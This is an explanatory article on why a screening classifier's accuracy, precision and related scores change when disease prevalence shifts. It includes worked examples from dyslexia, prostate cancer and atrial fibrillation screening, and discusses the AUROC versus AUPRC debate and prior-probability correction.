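# Why a Screening Classifier's Accuracy Can Fall When Disease Prevalence Changes

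## Screening classifiers and the scores used to judge them

*Machine learning and dyslexia* (Tamboer, Vorst and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer program that judges from a brain scan whether a person has dyslexia, a lasting difficulty with reading and spelling. The program classified 80% of people correctly in the first sample, but only 59% in a second sample, where dyslexia was much rarer.

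A program of this kind is a screening classifier. It combines measurements of a person into a single number, the score, and compares the score with a fixed cut-off. It flags people who score above the cut-off as possibly having the condition and clears everyone else. In the dyslexia study, the measurements were amounts of grey matter at 759 points in the brain, and the program had learned from examples how to combine them. Other tests use much simpler calculations. A doctor looking for prostate cancer can divide the blood level of a protein called prostate-specific antigen (PSA) by the volume of the man's prostate, and send him for a biopsy if the result, his PSA density, reaches a chosen value.

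Strictly speaking, screening means testing people who show no signs of illness. WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) distinguishes it from early diagnosis, in which doctors examine people who already have symptoms, and estimates that a screening programme tests thousands of people for every one whom doctors would examine because of symptoms. People flagged by a screening test are referred for a fuller examination, and only that examination can provide a diagnosis. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (Trevethan, 2017) explains that health services use the less certain test first because it is usually cheaper, quicker, safer and less unpleasant than the definitive one. *AI-enabled eye-movement and emerging multimodal frameworks for precision dyslexia screening* (Dutta, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) likewise reserves "diagnosis" for a formal assessment by a professional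 and treats a classifier's flag as a reason to arrange one.

The prevalence, or base rate, of a condition is the share of a group that has it, and it differs between people with symptoms and people without them. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008) reports that 22% of 1,295 patients who had gone to their family doctor with a painful and swollen or red leg had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. A textbook problem about mammography supposes that 1% of women who come for routine breast screening at the age of forty have cancer. An estimated 5 to 15% of the population has dyslexia.

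### The two-by-two table

To judge a classifier, researchers have to know who really has the condition. They use a separate examination that they trust more, called the reference standard, such as a biopsy for cancer or a battery of reading and spelling tests for dyslexia. Older papers call it the gold standard, a name that has lost some favour because these examinations can be wrong too.

Each person then has two labels, one from the reference standard and one from the classifier, and falls into one of four boxes. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give an example with 1,000 people:

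| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Cleared | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 80 are true positives and the 810 are true negatives. The classifier missed 20 people who have the condition (false negatives) and raised a false alarm for 90 who do not (false positives). All the usual scores come out of these four numbers:

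| Score | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of the group that has the condition | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the condition whom the classifier clears | 810 of 900 | 90% |
| Precision | Share of flagged people who have the condition | 80 of 170 | 47% |
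| Negative predictive value | Share of cleared people who do not have the condition | 810 of 830 | 98% |
| Accuracy | Share of all people classified correctly | 890 of 1,000 | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 80% and 90% | 85% |

Medicine and machine learning use different words for some of the same scores. Machine-learning papers use "recall" for sensitivity, and medical papers use "positive predictive value" for precision.

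In the first table, sensitivity is calculated only from the column of people with the condition, and specificity only from the column of people without it. Precision and negative predictive value are calculated along the rows, so each combines sick and healthy people. Accuracy uses all four boxes. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, point out that accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of sick and healthy people in the study. The example has nine healthy people for every sick one, so the accuracy of 89% is close to the specificity of 90%. Balanced accuracy gives the two columns equal weight however many people each contains. Precision, negative predictive value and accuracy therefore depend on the prevalence, while sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy, by arithmetic at least, do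 not.

Sensitivity and precision are the two scores people most often confuse. Both have the 80 true positives as their numerator, but in the example sensitivity is 80% and precision is 47%. In the mammography problem, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer. Of those 10, 8 get a positive mammogram, as do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. A woman with a positive result therefore has an 8 in 103 chance of having cancer, or about 8%. Most people without training guess 70 or 80%, close to the test's sensitivity. Trevethan compares the mistake to reasoning that, because dogs have four legs, an animal with four legs is probably a dog.

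People solve such problems more often when the figures are given as counts of people instead of percentages, though most still get them wrong. *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* (Neth, Gradwohl and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis in which about 4% of people solved them with percentages and 24% with counts out of 1,000.

Another common score is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds of having the condition. In the example, the classifier flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 8. Before the test, the odds are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Among flagged people, they are 80 to 90, or 8 to 9. Like sensitivity and specificity, the likelihood ratio does not depend on how many people are sick or healthy.

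The other measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is calculated from the classifier's raw scores and cannot be calculated from the table. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and a value of 1 means that everyone with the condition scores higher than everyone without it. Researchers like the AUROC because it does not depend on the choice of cut-off.

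The counts in the two-by-two table depend on the cut-off. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) shows how much, using the PSA densities of 2,162 men who had a biopsy after a raised PSA level. With the cut-off at 0.08, the test flagged 489 of the 499 men who had a clinically significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%, but cleared only 263 of the 1,663 who did not, a specificity of 16%. In the same men, a cut-off of 0.15 gave a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 57%, while a cut-off of 0.05 gave a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 3%. Sensitivity is not very informative without specificity, because a test that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%.

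### Why study samples are often half cases

In the first dyslexia sample, 22 of the 49 students had dyslexia, a far higher proportion than in any ordinary group of students. This is normal for early studies of a classifier, largely because of cost. Only people with the condition contribute to the estimate of sensitivity, so a study that needs 100 of them must examine about 1,000 people if the prevalence is 10%, and about 10,000 if it is 1%. Researchers who instead recruit 100 people already diagnosed with the condition and 100 known to be free of it need only 200. When the study uses brain scans, the saving can determine whether it happens. Grunau and Linn describe the prevalence in such a study as artificial because the researcher sets it according to budget, time, convenience and which patients are available.

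How much a researcher loses by this depends on where the healthy people come from. Biesheuvel and colleagues took all 289 patients with a clot from their group of 1,295 and randomly drew an equal number of the 1,006 patients without one, which raised the prevalence from 22% to 50%. They repeated the draw 100 times. Because they knew they had kept 289 of the 1,006, they could count each of those patients as 3.48 people, and the precision of a blood test for clots was then 0.30, the same as in the full group. This correction is impossible in most studies. When the cases come from one place and the healthy volunteers from another, nobody knows how large a population either group represents, so the researchers cannot calculate the weights. The precision measured in such a study applies only to the mixture of people the researchers put together.

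Researchers have a separate reason to balance the two groups when training a classifier. A program learns by adjusting itself until it makes few errors on its examples, so when cases are rare it can do well by ignoring them. A program that cleared all 1,000 people in the table would be right about 900 of them. Its 90% accuracy would beat that of the classifier in the example, but it would be useless because it would miss every case. *Machine Learning Classification of Cryopathy Syndromes* (2026) lists this bias towards the larger group among the central difficulties of machine learning in medicine.

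The usual remedy is to make the number of examples in each class more equal. *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Disease Classification* (2026) started with 60,361 normal chest X-rays and 1,390 showing pneumonia, and cut the normal images to 3,616, the size of its COVID-19 group. Other studies duplicate or synthesise extra cases instead. Among the studies covered by *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), 45 rebalanced their training data, 39 of them by adding to the smaller group.

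A researcher with plenty of data can balance the training set and leave the proportion of cases in the test group unchanged. Small studies rarely can, because they have to use the same few people for both training and testing, so their reported accuracy refers to a group that is about half cases. Many dyslexia studies are like this. *Combine Virtual Reality and Machine-Learning to Identify the Presence of Dyslexia* (2025) deliberately used equal numbers of people with and without dyslexia to try to avoid bias. Of the eye-movement studies that Dutta and colleagues reviewed, one had 48 people with dyslexia and 49 without, and another had 15 of each.

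### Cross-validation and external validation

A classifier nearly always performs better on the people it was trained on than on new people, because it learns accidental patterns along with real ones. For example, a feature may happen to be more common among the training patients than among later ones. Statisticians call this overfitting. A fair test needs people who were not in the training data, and researchers have two ways of getting them.

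Cross-validation tests a classifier on people from the original sample who were left out of training. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) describes the common version, in which researchers split the sample into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. The estimate is the average of the ten results. Tamboer and colleagues used a variant suited to a very small sample. They trained on 21 students with dyslexia and 21 without, tested on the one remaining student with dyslexia and one of the six remaining without, and did this 10,000 times with fresh random draws. Each student was therefore classified many times, and the majority classification was correct for 39 of the 49 students, which gives the 80% accuracy.

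The people left out in each round of cross-validation come from the same sample as the rest. The same researchers recruited them in the same way, scanned them on the same machine and applied the same definition of dyslexia, and the proportion of cases is the same. Proper cross-validation estimates how the classifier would do with more people of the same kind, recruited in the same way. It can detect overfitting but not a problem that affects the whole sample.

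External validation tests a model on different people from those used to develop it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, require researchers to apply the finished model without refitting it to the new data and measure how good its predictions are. A validation study tests whether the result is reproducible if the new people resemble the original ones, and whether the model is transportable if they come from a different population or setting. In the second case, Riley and colleagues expect performance to change, because the mix of patients differs and a measurement may relate to the disease somewhat differently. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that good performance in one new place does not guarantee good performance in the next.

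The 59% accuracy comes from an external validation. Tamboer and colleagues ran the classifier they had trained on first-year psychology students, unchanged, on the scans of 876 young adults from the general population. Dyslexia was rarer in this group, but the group also differed from the students in schooling, and the researchers had to rely on self-reported diagnoses from their school days. Because all of these things changed at once, we can't tell from the 59% alone how much each one affected accuracy.

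## What a change in prevalence does to accuracy, precision and recall

Arithmetic can settle part of what the dyslexia study left open. Suppose an unchanged classifier is used in a group where the condition is rarer, but cases and non-cases each have the same distribution of features as before. This is called a prevalence shift, or label shift. The classifier flags the same share of sick people and clears the same share of healthy people, so its sensitivity (recall) and specificity stay the same. Monaghan and colleagues treat both as stable properties of a test, though they concede that study design and the population's make-up can make them vary in practice. With both rates fixed, any change in the other scores comes from the changed proportions of sick and healthy people.

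### Accuracy

Let p be the prevalence, written as a fraction. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, shows that all the usual scores from the two-by-two table follow from sensitivity, specificity, prevalence and the number of people. Accuracy, the weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, has the simplest formula:

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

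A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly classifies about 90% of people, whether half of them are sick or one in a hundred.

If sensitivity and specificity differ, accuracy moves towards the specificity as the disease gets rarer, but cannot go past it. The change in accuracy equals the change in prevalence multiplied by sensitivity minus specificity. If prevalence falls from 50% in one sample to 5% in another group, accuracy changes by 45% of that difference, so a fall of 20 percentage points requires a sensitivity about 44 points higher than the specificity.

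| Classifier | Accuracy at 50% prevalence | Accuracy at 5% prevalence | Precision at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | 90% | 90% | 32% |
| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 60% | 78% | 62% | 11% |
| Sensitivity 40%, specificity 99% | 70% | 96% | 68% |
| Flags nobody | 50% | 95% | none |

A real example of a lopsided classifier like the second one is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports its results on 894 women, of whom 434 (49%) had a malignant tumour. With a deliberately low cut-off of 10%, the model flagged 414 of those 434 women and cleared 296 of the 460 with a benign tumour, so its sensitivity was 95%, its specificity 64% and its accuracy 79%. If only 5% of the women had had cancer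 and sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, its accuracy would have been 66%.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing accuracies from samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful. This matters most when sensitivity and specificity are far apart. Readers can correct for prevalence using the formula above if a study reports both rates, but not if it reports only accuracy.

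Even then, readers can sometimes work out how far prevalence alone could have lowered the accuracy. In the first dyslexia sample, the program classified 39 of 49 students correctly, and 22 of the 49 had dyslexia. Prevalence alone could lower the accuracy most if the program had been right about all 22 and therefore about 17 of the 27 students without dyslexia, a specificity of 63%. With those rates, the accuracy could not fall below 63% however rare dyslexia became, but it was 59% in the second sample. Chance could account for a gap this small, since 27 students give only a rough estimate of specificity. But prevalence would explain most of the fall only if the program had missed almost nobody with dyslexia in the first sample.

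### Flagging nobody

A rule that flags nobody has an accuracy of 1 − p, the share of healthy people. At a prevalence of 5%, its accuracy is 95%, compared with 90% for a classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity. A classifier with 40% sensitivity and 99% specificity is only about one point more accurate than the rule.

A classifier is more accurate than the rule of clearing everyone only if its precision is above 50%. Compared with that rule, each true positive corrects an error and each false alarm creates one, so the classifier must produce more true positives than false alarms. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity does so when prevalence is above 10%. With 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity, prevalence must be above about 30%, and with 40% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it must be above about 2.4%.

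Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, gave an early statement of this problem for psychological tests. Clinicians can often make a correct diagnosis by guessing the most common one among their patients. Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that, for most tests in the clinical literature of their day, readers could not easily find out whether this was true.

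Beating the accuracy of a rule that labels everyone healthy is a demanding standard for a screening test, because accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. At 5% prevalence, a classifier with 90% sensitivity can be less accurate than that rule, even though it finds 45 of the 50 sick people in every 1,000. Whether finding those 45 is worth the false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which also determines where the cut-off should be.

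### Precision

Precision depends on prevalence much more strongly than accuracy does:

precision = p × sensitivity ÷ (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

The numerator is the share of the whole group who are sick and flagged. The denominator adds the share who are healthy and flagged. As the disease gets rarer, the first quantity shrinks towards zero while the second grows slightly. For a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the scores are:

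| Score | Prevalence 50% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | 50% | 32% | 8% |
| Negative predictive value | 90% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 score | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

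Among 1,000 people at 1% prevalence, the classifier flags 9 of the 10 sick people and 99 of the 990 healthy people, which is 11 false alarms for every case it finds. Negative predictive value rises as prevalence falls, but part of the improvement is trivial, because at 1% prevalence a person is 99% likely to be healthy before any test.

Smartphone apps that check for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, show the size of the effect in practice. They use the phone's camera to measure the pulse in a fingertip. *Accuracy of Smartphone Camera Applications for Detecting Atrial Fibrillation* (O'Sullivan, Grigg and colleagues, 2020) pooled ten studies with 3,852 participants, 24% of whom had the condition. The pooled sensitivity was 94.2% and the specificity 95.8%. At a prevalence of 24%, the formula turns these rates into a precision of 88%. But the apps are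 meant to find people who don't know they have the condition, and the paper used two estimates of its prevalence among Americans over 65, 1.3% and 3.2%. Its model gave a precision of 19.3% at the lower prevalence and 37.5% at the higher. (The formula gives slightly more, 23% and 43%.) The negative predictive value was at least 99.8% in both cases.

When a disease is rare, specificity matters far more to precision than sensitivity does, because almost everyone who takes the test is healthy. Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012), in *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, compared two blood tests for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the person ill. The first test had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99%, and the second had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. They assumed these rates were the same in every country,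 which they admitted was somewhat artificial. In the United States, where 4.7% of people had the infection, switching to the second test would produce 37.7 additional false positives for each additional true positive. The figure was 4.6 in Mexico, where 28.8% had the infection, and 1.5 in the Ivory Coast, where 54.6% had it.

### F1, the Matthews coefficient and the precision-recall curve

Several popular scores include precision, so they fall along with it. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that lies closer to the smaller of the two. In the table above, it falls from 0.90 to 0.15 although recall never changes. The F1 score also depends on which group the researcher calls positive. At 5% prevalence, the classifier has an F1 score of 0.47 for finding sick people and 0.94 for finding healthy ones. Of the 32 scores that Van Calster and colleagues examined,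 F1 was the only one that failed both of their tests. They tested whether a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected score, and whether the score either measures purely statistical performance or properly accounts for the costs of errors.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the classifier's predictions and the true labels, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no correlation. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) proposes it as the standard score for classifiers because it is high only when sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value are all high. Li objects that precision and negative predictive value are not properties of the classifier, so a good classifier may well have low precision in some group. This objection is decisive when the question is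 whether a classifier has got worse between two samples, because the MCC in the table falls from 0.80 to 0.26 although the classifier has not changed. In Li's simulations of 18 scores, the AUROC varied least when prevalence changed.

The precision-recall curve shows how precision changes as lowering the cut-off raises recall. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUPRC, which they usually calculate as the average precision. They rank everyone by score, work out the precision at each sick person's position, and average the results.

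A classifier scores ten people, two of whom are sick, and the sick people have the second and fourth highest scores. The precision is 1 in 2 at the first sick person and 2 in 4 at the second, so the average precision is 0.50. There are 16 ways to pair a sick person with a healthy one, and the sick person scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 0.81.

If we replace each healthy person with ten healthy people who have nearly the same score, the sick person has the higher score in 130 of 160 pairs, and the AUROC is still 0.81. But the two sick people now rank 11th and 22nd, so the precision at each is 1 in 11 and the average precision is 0.09.

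Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated classifiers of three different qualities on 10,000 people, with one case for every 1, 9 or 99 non-cases, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUROC was the same at all three ratios, while its AUPRC changed drastically. In another simulation, a cut-off with the same sensitivity and specificity at both ratios gave a precision of 0.87 with 1 case to 9 non-cases and 0.39 with 1 to 99.

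A classifier that gives people random scores has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the prevalence from the AUPRC, dividing by it, and a third rescaling, but none made results from different samples comparable, because the effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. A researcher can calculate the precision at any prevalence from the whole ROC curve, which gives the sensitivity and specificity at every cut-off, but not from the AUPRC alone.

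### How the stable scores can mislead

Balanced accuracy and AUROC do not change under a prevalence shift, so they cannot show how many false alarms to expect. The classifier with 11 false alarms for every case at 1% prevalence has a balanced accuracy of 90%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) warns that programs looking for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet, can produce a prohibitive number of false alarms even at a low false-positive rate when nearly all the patients are free of cancer.

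The AUROC is also limited because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91. No woman's estimated risk would then reach 10%, so using the model would mean advising all of them against extensive surgery, including those almost certain to have cancer. They conclude that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

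The AUROC also changes if the additional healthy people are unusually easy to classify. Richardson and colleagues tested this on a program that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target. When they changed the number of negative examples by drawing at random from the existing ones, the AUROC did not change. When they added copies of the lowest-scoring negative example, the AUROC rose and the AUPRC stayed the same. The program was no better at the difficult cases in either experiment. The second experiment was not a pure prevalence shift because it also changed what a typical non-case looked like.

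### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue against the common machine-learning advice to prefer the AUPRC over the AUROC whenever cases are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that gave this advice. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only works that do not give it.

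Their main argument is mathematical. The AUROC is calculated by finding, for each sick person, the share of healthy people who score higher, then averaging these shares and subtracting the result from 1. The AUPRC calculation starts from the same shares, but divides each by the proportion of the whole group that scores at least as high as that sick person. It then averages the results, multiplies by the proportion of healthy people and subtracts from 1. The division gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, because few people score that high.

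In the earlier ranking of ten people, swapping the first two, so that the sick one comes first, raises the average precision from 0.50 to 0.75. Swapping the third and fourth raises it only to 0.58. Either swap raises the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88. McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between the two scores should therefore depend on which errors matter most, and that the rarity of cases does not determine this. They recommend the AUPRC where false positives are expensive, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. For early cancer screening they recommend the AUROC, because the cases that a screening test misses are the ones with low scores.

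They also found that optimizing for the AUPRC can disadvantage groups in which the disease is rarer. They simulated two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made whichever small change to the ranking most improved the AUPRC. Nearly all the benefit went to the 5% group, and in the more realistic version the ranking of the 1% group got worse. When they used the AUROC instead, both groups improved about equally. The evidence from four real datasets was weaker, with mixed results where the two groups had similar prevalences and a clearer effect where the prevalences differed more.

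Statisticians have mostly agreed about the AUROC. Richardson and colleagues, whose paper was under review when McDermott's first appeared, cite McDermott's paper in support of their own conclusion. Van Calster and colleagues write that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" and add that the AUPRC leaves out true negatives, which usually matter in medicine.

Some researchers who build classifiers for rare conditions still prefer the AUPRC. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* calls it essential, citing models that predict from a tissue slide whether a tumour has high levels of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. About 21% of the slides were positive. The AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 looked passable, but the AUPRC was only 0.41 to 0.45, and at the default cut-off the models found just 7 or 8% of the positive slides.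 This last figure, though the most alarming, is a poor argument for the AUPRC because it results from the choice of cut-off, which affects neither the AUPRC nor the AUROC.

*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) makes a better argument. It studies a rare electrical fault in the heart, with 471 negative recordings for every positive one, and chooses between models by average precision because a screening tool operates at the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues assume instead that a screening tool has a low cut-off. Either can be true, depending on how many people the health service can examine. If it can examine only the top 1%, errors further down the ranking make no difference. If it sets a low cut-off to miss very few cases, it will flag everyone near the top, so their order doesn't matter.

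This disagreement is about comparing models on the same data. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* agrees with the critics that average precision is unsuitable for comparing one model across two samples with different disease prevalence.

### Likelihood ratios and two-stage screening

Unlike the AUROC, the likelihood ratio converts directly into precision. For a flag, it is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate (1 − specificity), and Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then takes a simple form:

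odds of disease after a flag = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

With 90% sensitivity and specificity, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9. At 5% prevalence, the odds of disease are 1 to 19 before the test and 9 to 19 after a positive result, so precision is 9/28, or 32%. Precision is above 50% only if the likelihood ratio is larger than the odds against disease, which are 19 to 1 at 5% prevalence and 99 to 1 at 1%. A test with 90% sensitivity therefore needs a specificity above 95.3% at 5% prevalence and above 99.1% at 1%.

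Flores and colleagues use the same multiplication to move a model's probabilities from one prevalence to another. Suppose a model developed on a sample with 50% cases gives someone a 90% probability of disease, or odds of 9 to 1. In a group with 5% prevalence, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the same person's odds are 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. This adjustment works only if the model's probabilities were right for the original sample.

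The usual way to raise precision is to give a second test only to people the first test flags. Suppose both tests have 90% sensitivity and specificity and their errors are independent, meaning that among both the healthy and the sick, an error on the first test doesn't change the chance of an error on the second. At 5% prevalence, the odds of disease start at 1 to 19. Each positive result multiplies them by 9, so after two the odds are 81 to 19 and the precision is 81%.

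Among 20,000 people, 1,000 (5%) are sick. The first test flags 900 of them and 1,900 healthy people. The second flags 810 of those 900 and 190 of those 1,900. Using both tests raises precision from 32% to 81% but lowers sensitivity from 90% to 81%, because the second test misses some cases the first one found. The two 81% figures match only by coincidence. At 1% prevalence, the two tests together would have the same sensitivity but a precision of 45%.

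Independence is a strong assumption. Someone who reads slowly because a test is not in their first language may do badly on two reading tests for dyslexia for the same reason, and the second test would then repeat the first one's false alarm. The table shows what happens to the 20,000 people when the results of the two tests are correlated to the same degree among the sick and among the healthy:

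| Correlation between the tests | Sick people flagged twice | Healthy people flagged twice | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 810 | 190 | 81% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 828 | 532 | 61% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 855 | 1,045 | 45% | 85.5% |
| 1 (same result every time) | 900 | 1,900 | 32% | 90% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the number of healthy people flagged twice, while adding only 18 to the number of sick people found. At a correlation of 1, the second test adds no information. A second test is most useful when it measures something different from the first, so that the two err for different reasons. Multiplying likelihood ratios from two separate studies assumes that the correlation is zero, which researchers can check only by giving both tests to the same people.

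## How prevalence and the cost of errors set the right cut-off

The calculations so far kept the cut-off fixed as the disease became rarer, but the people using a classifier can also move it. The best cut-off depends on the prevalence and on how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm.

### Correcting the probabilities

Many classifiers turn their score into a probability that a person has the condition. A probability of 80% means that about 80 of every 100 training examples with similar measurements had the condition. These probabilities therefore depend partly on how many sick people the researchers chose to recruit.

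Suppose half of the training sample was sick, and that among people with one particular set of measurements, 80 were sick and 20 were healthy. In a population with 5% prevalence, there are 19 healthy people for every sick one. If these measurements are as common among the sick and among the healthy as they were in the training sample, then for every 80 sick people with them there are now 19 × 20 = 380 healthy ones. Someone with these measurements has an 80 in 460 chance of being sick, or 17%, but the classifier still gives 80%.

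Bayes' theorem gives the general rule, as it does for a test result. Dividing the predicted odds by the old prior odds, which come from the prevalence alone, leaves the likelihood ratio of the person's measurements. Multiplying that by the new prior odds gives the right answer for the new place:

new odds = predicted odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

In the example, the predicted odds are 4 to 1, the old prior odds are 1 to 1, and the new prior odds are 1 to 19. The corrected odds are therefore 4 to 19, which is again a probability of 17%.

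Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent formula. He thought it remarkable because it relaxes a basic assumption of machine learning, that training and test examples come from the same population. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived the same correction, which they described as well known, and extended it to cases where the new prevalence is unknown. Their procedure starts with the training prevalence as its estimate, corrects each person's probability, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats the last two steps until the estimate stops changing.

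An older method estimates prevalence from the share of people the classifier flags. If a classifier with 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity flags 19% of a new group, the prevalence there must be about 5%. On artificial data with a true prevalence of 10%, Saerens and colleagues' procedure estimated 14.7% and the older method estimated 18.1%.

They also trained neural networks on three sets of medical records, using 50 people from each class, and tested them on groups in which the rarer class made up 20%. Correcting for the true prevalence raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders, and from 91.3% to 92.6% for breast cancer. For diabetes and liver disorders, even the corrected accuracy was below the 80% that would come from always choosing the more common class. The correction probably improved accuracy mostly by making the networks choose the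 rarer class less often.

The formula needs the training prevalence, which some models don't have. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) covers models that answer a question without any training on that task, and substitutes the average of their predictions on a set of development examples. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) takes a small local sample with known outcomes and multiplies everyone's odds by the single factor that makes the average probability match the local share of cases. This method doesn't need a training prevalence, but it requires waiting for the outcomes, which can take years.

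*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool for choosing antibiotics that predicts whether an infection will resist a given drug before the laboratory result arrives. A doctor can enter the local resistance rate, and the tool adjusts its probabilities using the formula above. The researchers tested this correction on four hospitals, each time training on three and predicting for the fourth. In five comparisons, the resistance rate in the new hospital differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points. The correction reduced the calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, in four of the five, and the mean fell from 0.061 to 0.037. More than half of the error remained even though the researchers used the hospital's true resistance rate, which a doctor would have to estimate.

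### When the correction is valid

The correction assumes a pure prevalence shift, which is plausible when the disease causes the measurements. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak, which makes a person with the symptoms more likely to have the disease but doesn't change the symptoms the disease causes.

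Correcting a model's predictions for a new prevalence assumes that sick people have the same mix of measurements in both populations, and that healthy people do too. This assumption fails when the measurements are causes of the disease. Suppose a model uses only whether a person smokes, and a disease affects 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers. The prevalence is 11% in a town where half the people smoke and 3.8% in a town where a tenth do. The disease is rarer in the second town only because fewer people smoke, so a smoker there still has a 20% risk. The correction would wrongly lower this to about 7%, because 91% of sick people smoke in the first town but only 53% do in the second.

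Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, determine which situation applies by asking whether editing the image before the experts label it could change the label. If a biopsy decides whether a mole is cancerous, editing its photograph doesn't change the label, so the disease causes the image and the correction may be valid. If a dermatologist labels the mole "suspicious" by looking at the photograph, the image causes the label. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tried recalibration on 30 sets of medical images in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, and they require users to check the direction of causation before adjusting anything.

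Diagnosis usually has the right structure, in which the disease causes the measurements, but prediction of future illness often doesn't. Flores and colleagues assume this structure, which they think holds in many clinical settings. They set aside the opposite one, in which the measurements cause the outcome, though it often arises when the outcome is the time until some event. Many real models use both causes and effects of the disease. *An Information-theoretical Approach to Semi-supervised Learning under Covariate-shift* (2022) lists genes and living conditions among the causes of an illness and coughing and fever among its effects, and a doctor's model might well include all four.

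Even when a disease causes the measurements, it may not cause the same ones everywhere. Castro and colleagues distinguish a change in prevalence from a change in how the disease shows itself in the body. Researchers can't correct for the second kind of change without strong assumptions about it. A different scanner changes the images of both sick and healthy people. A different definition of the disease changes who counts as sick, and the only remedy may be to relabel some of the data. The dyslexia study had this last problem because its second sample relied on self-reported diagnoses.

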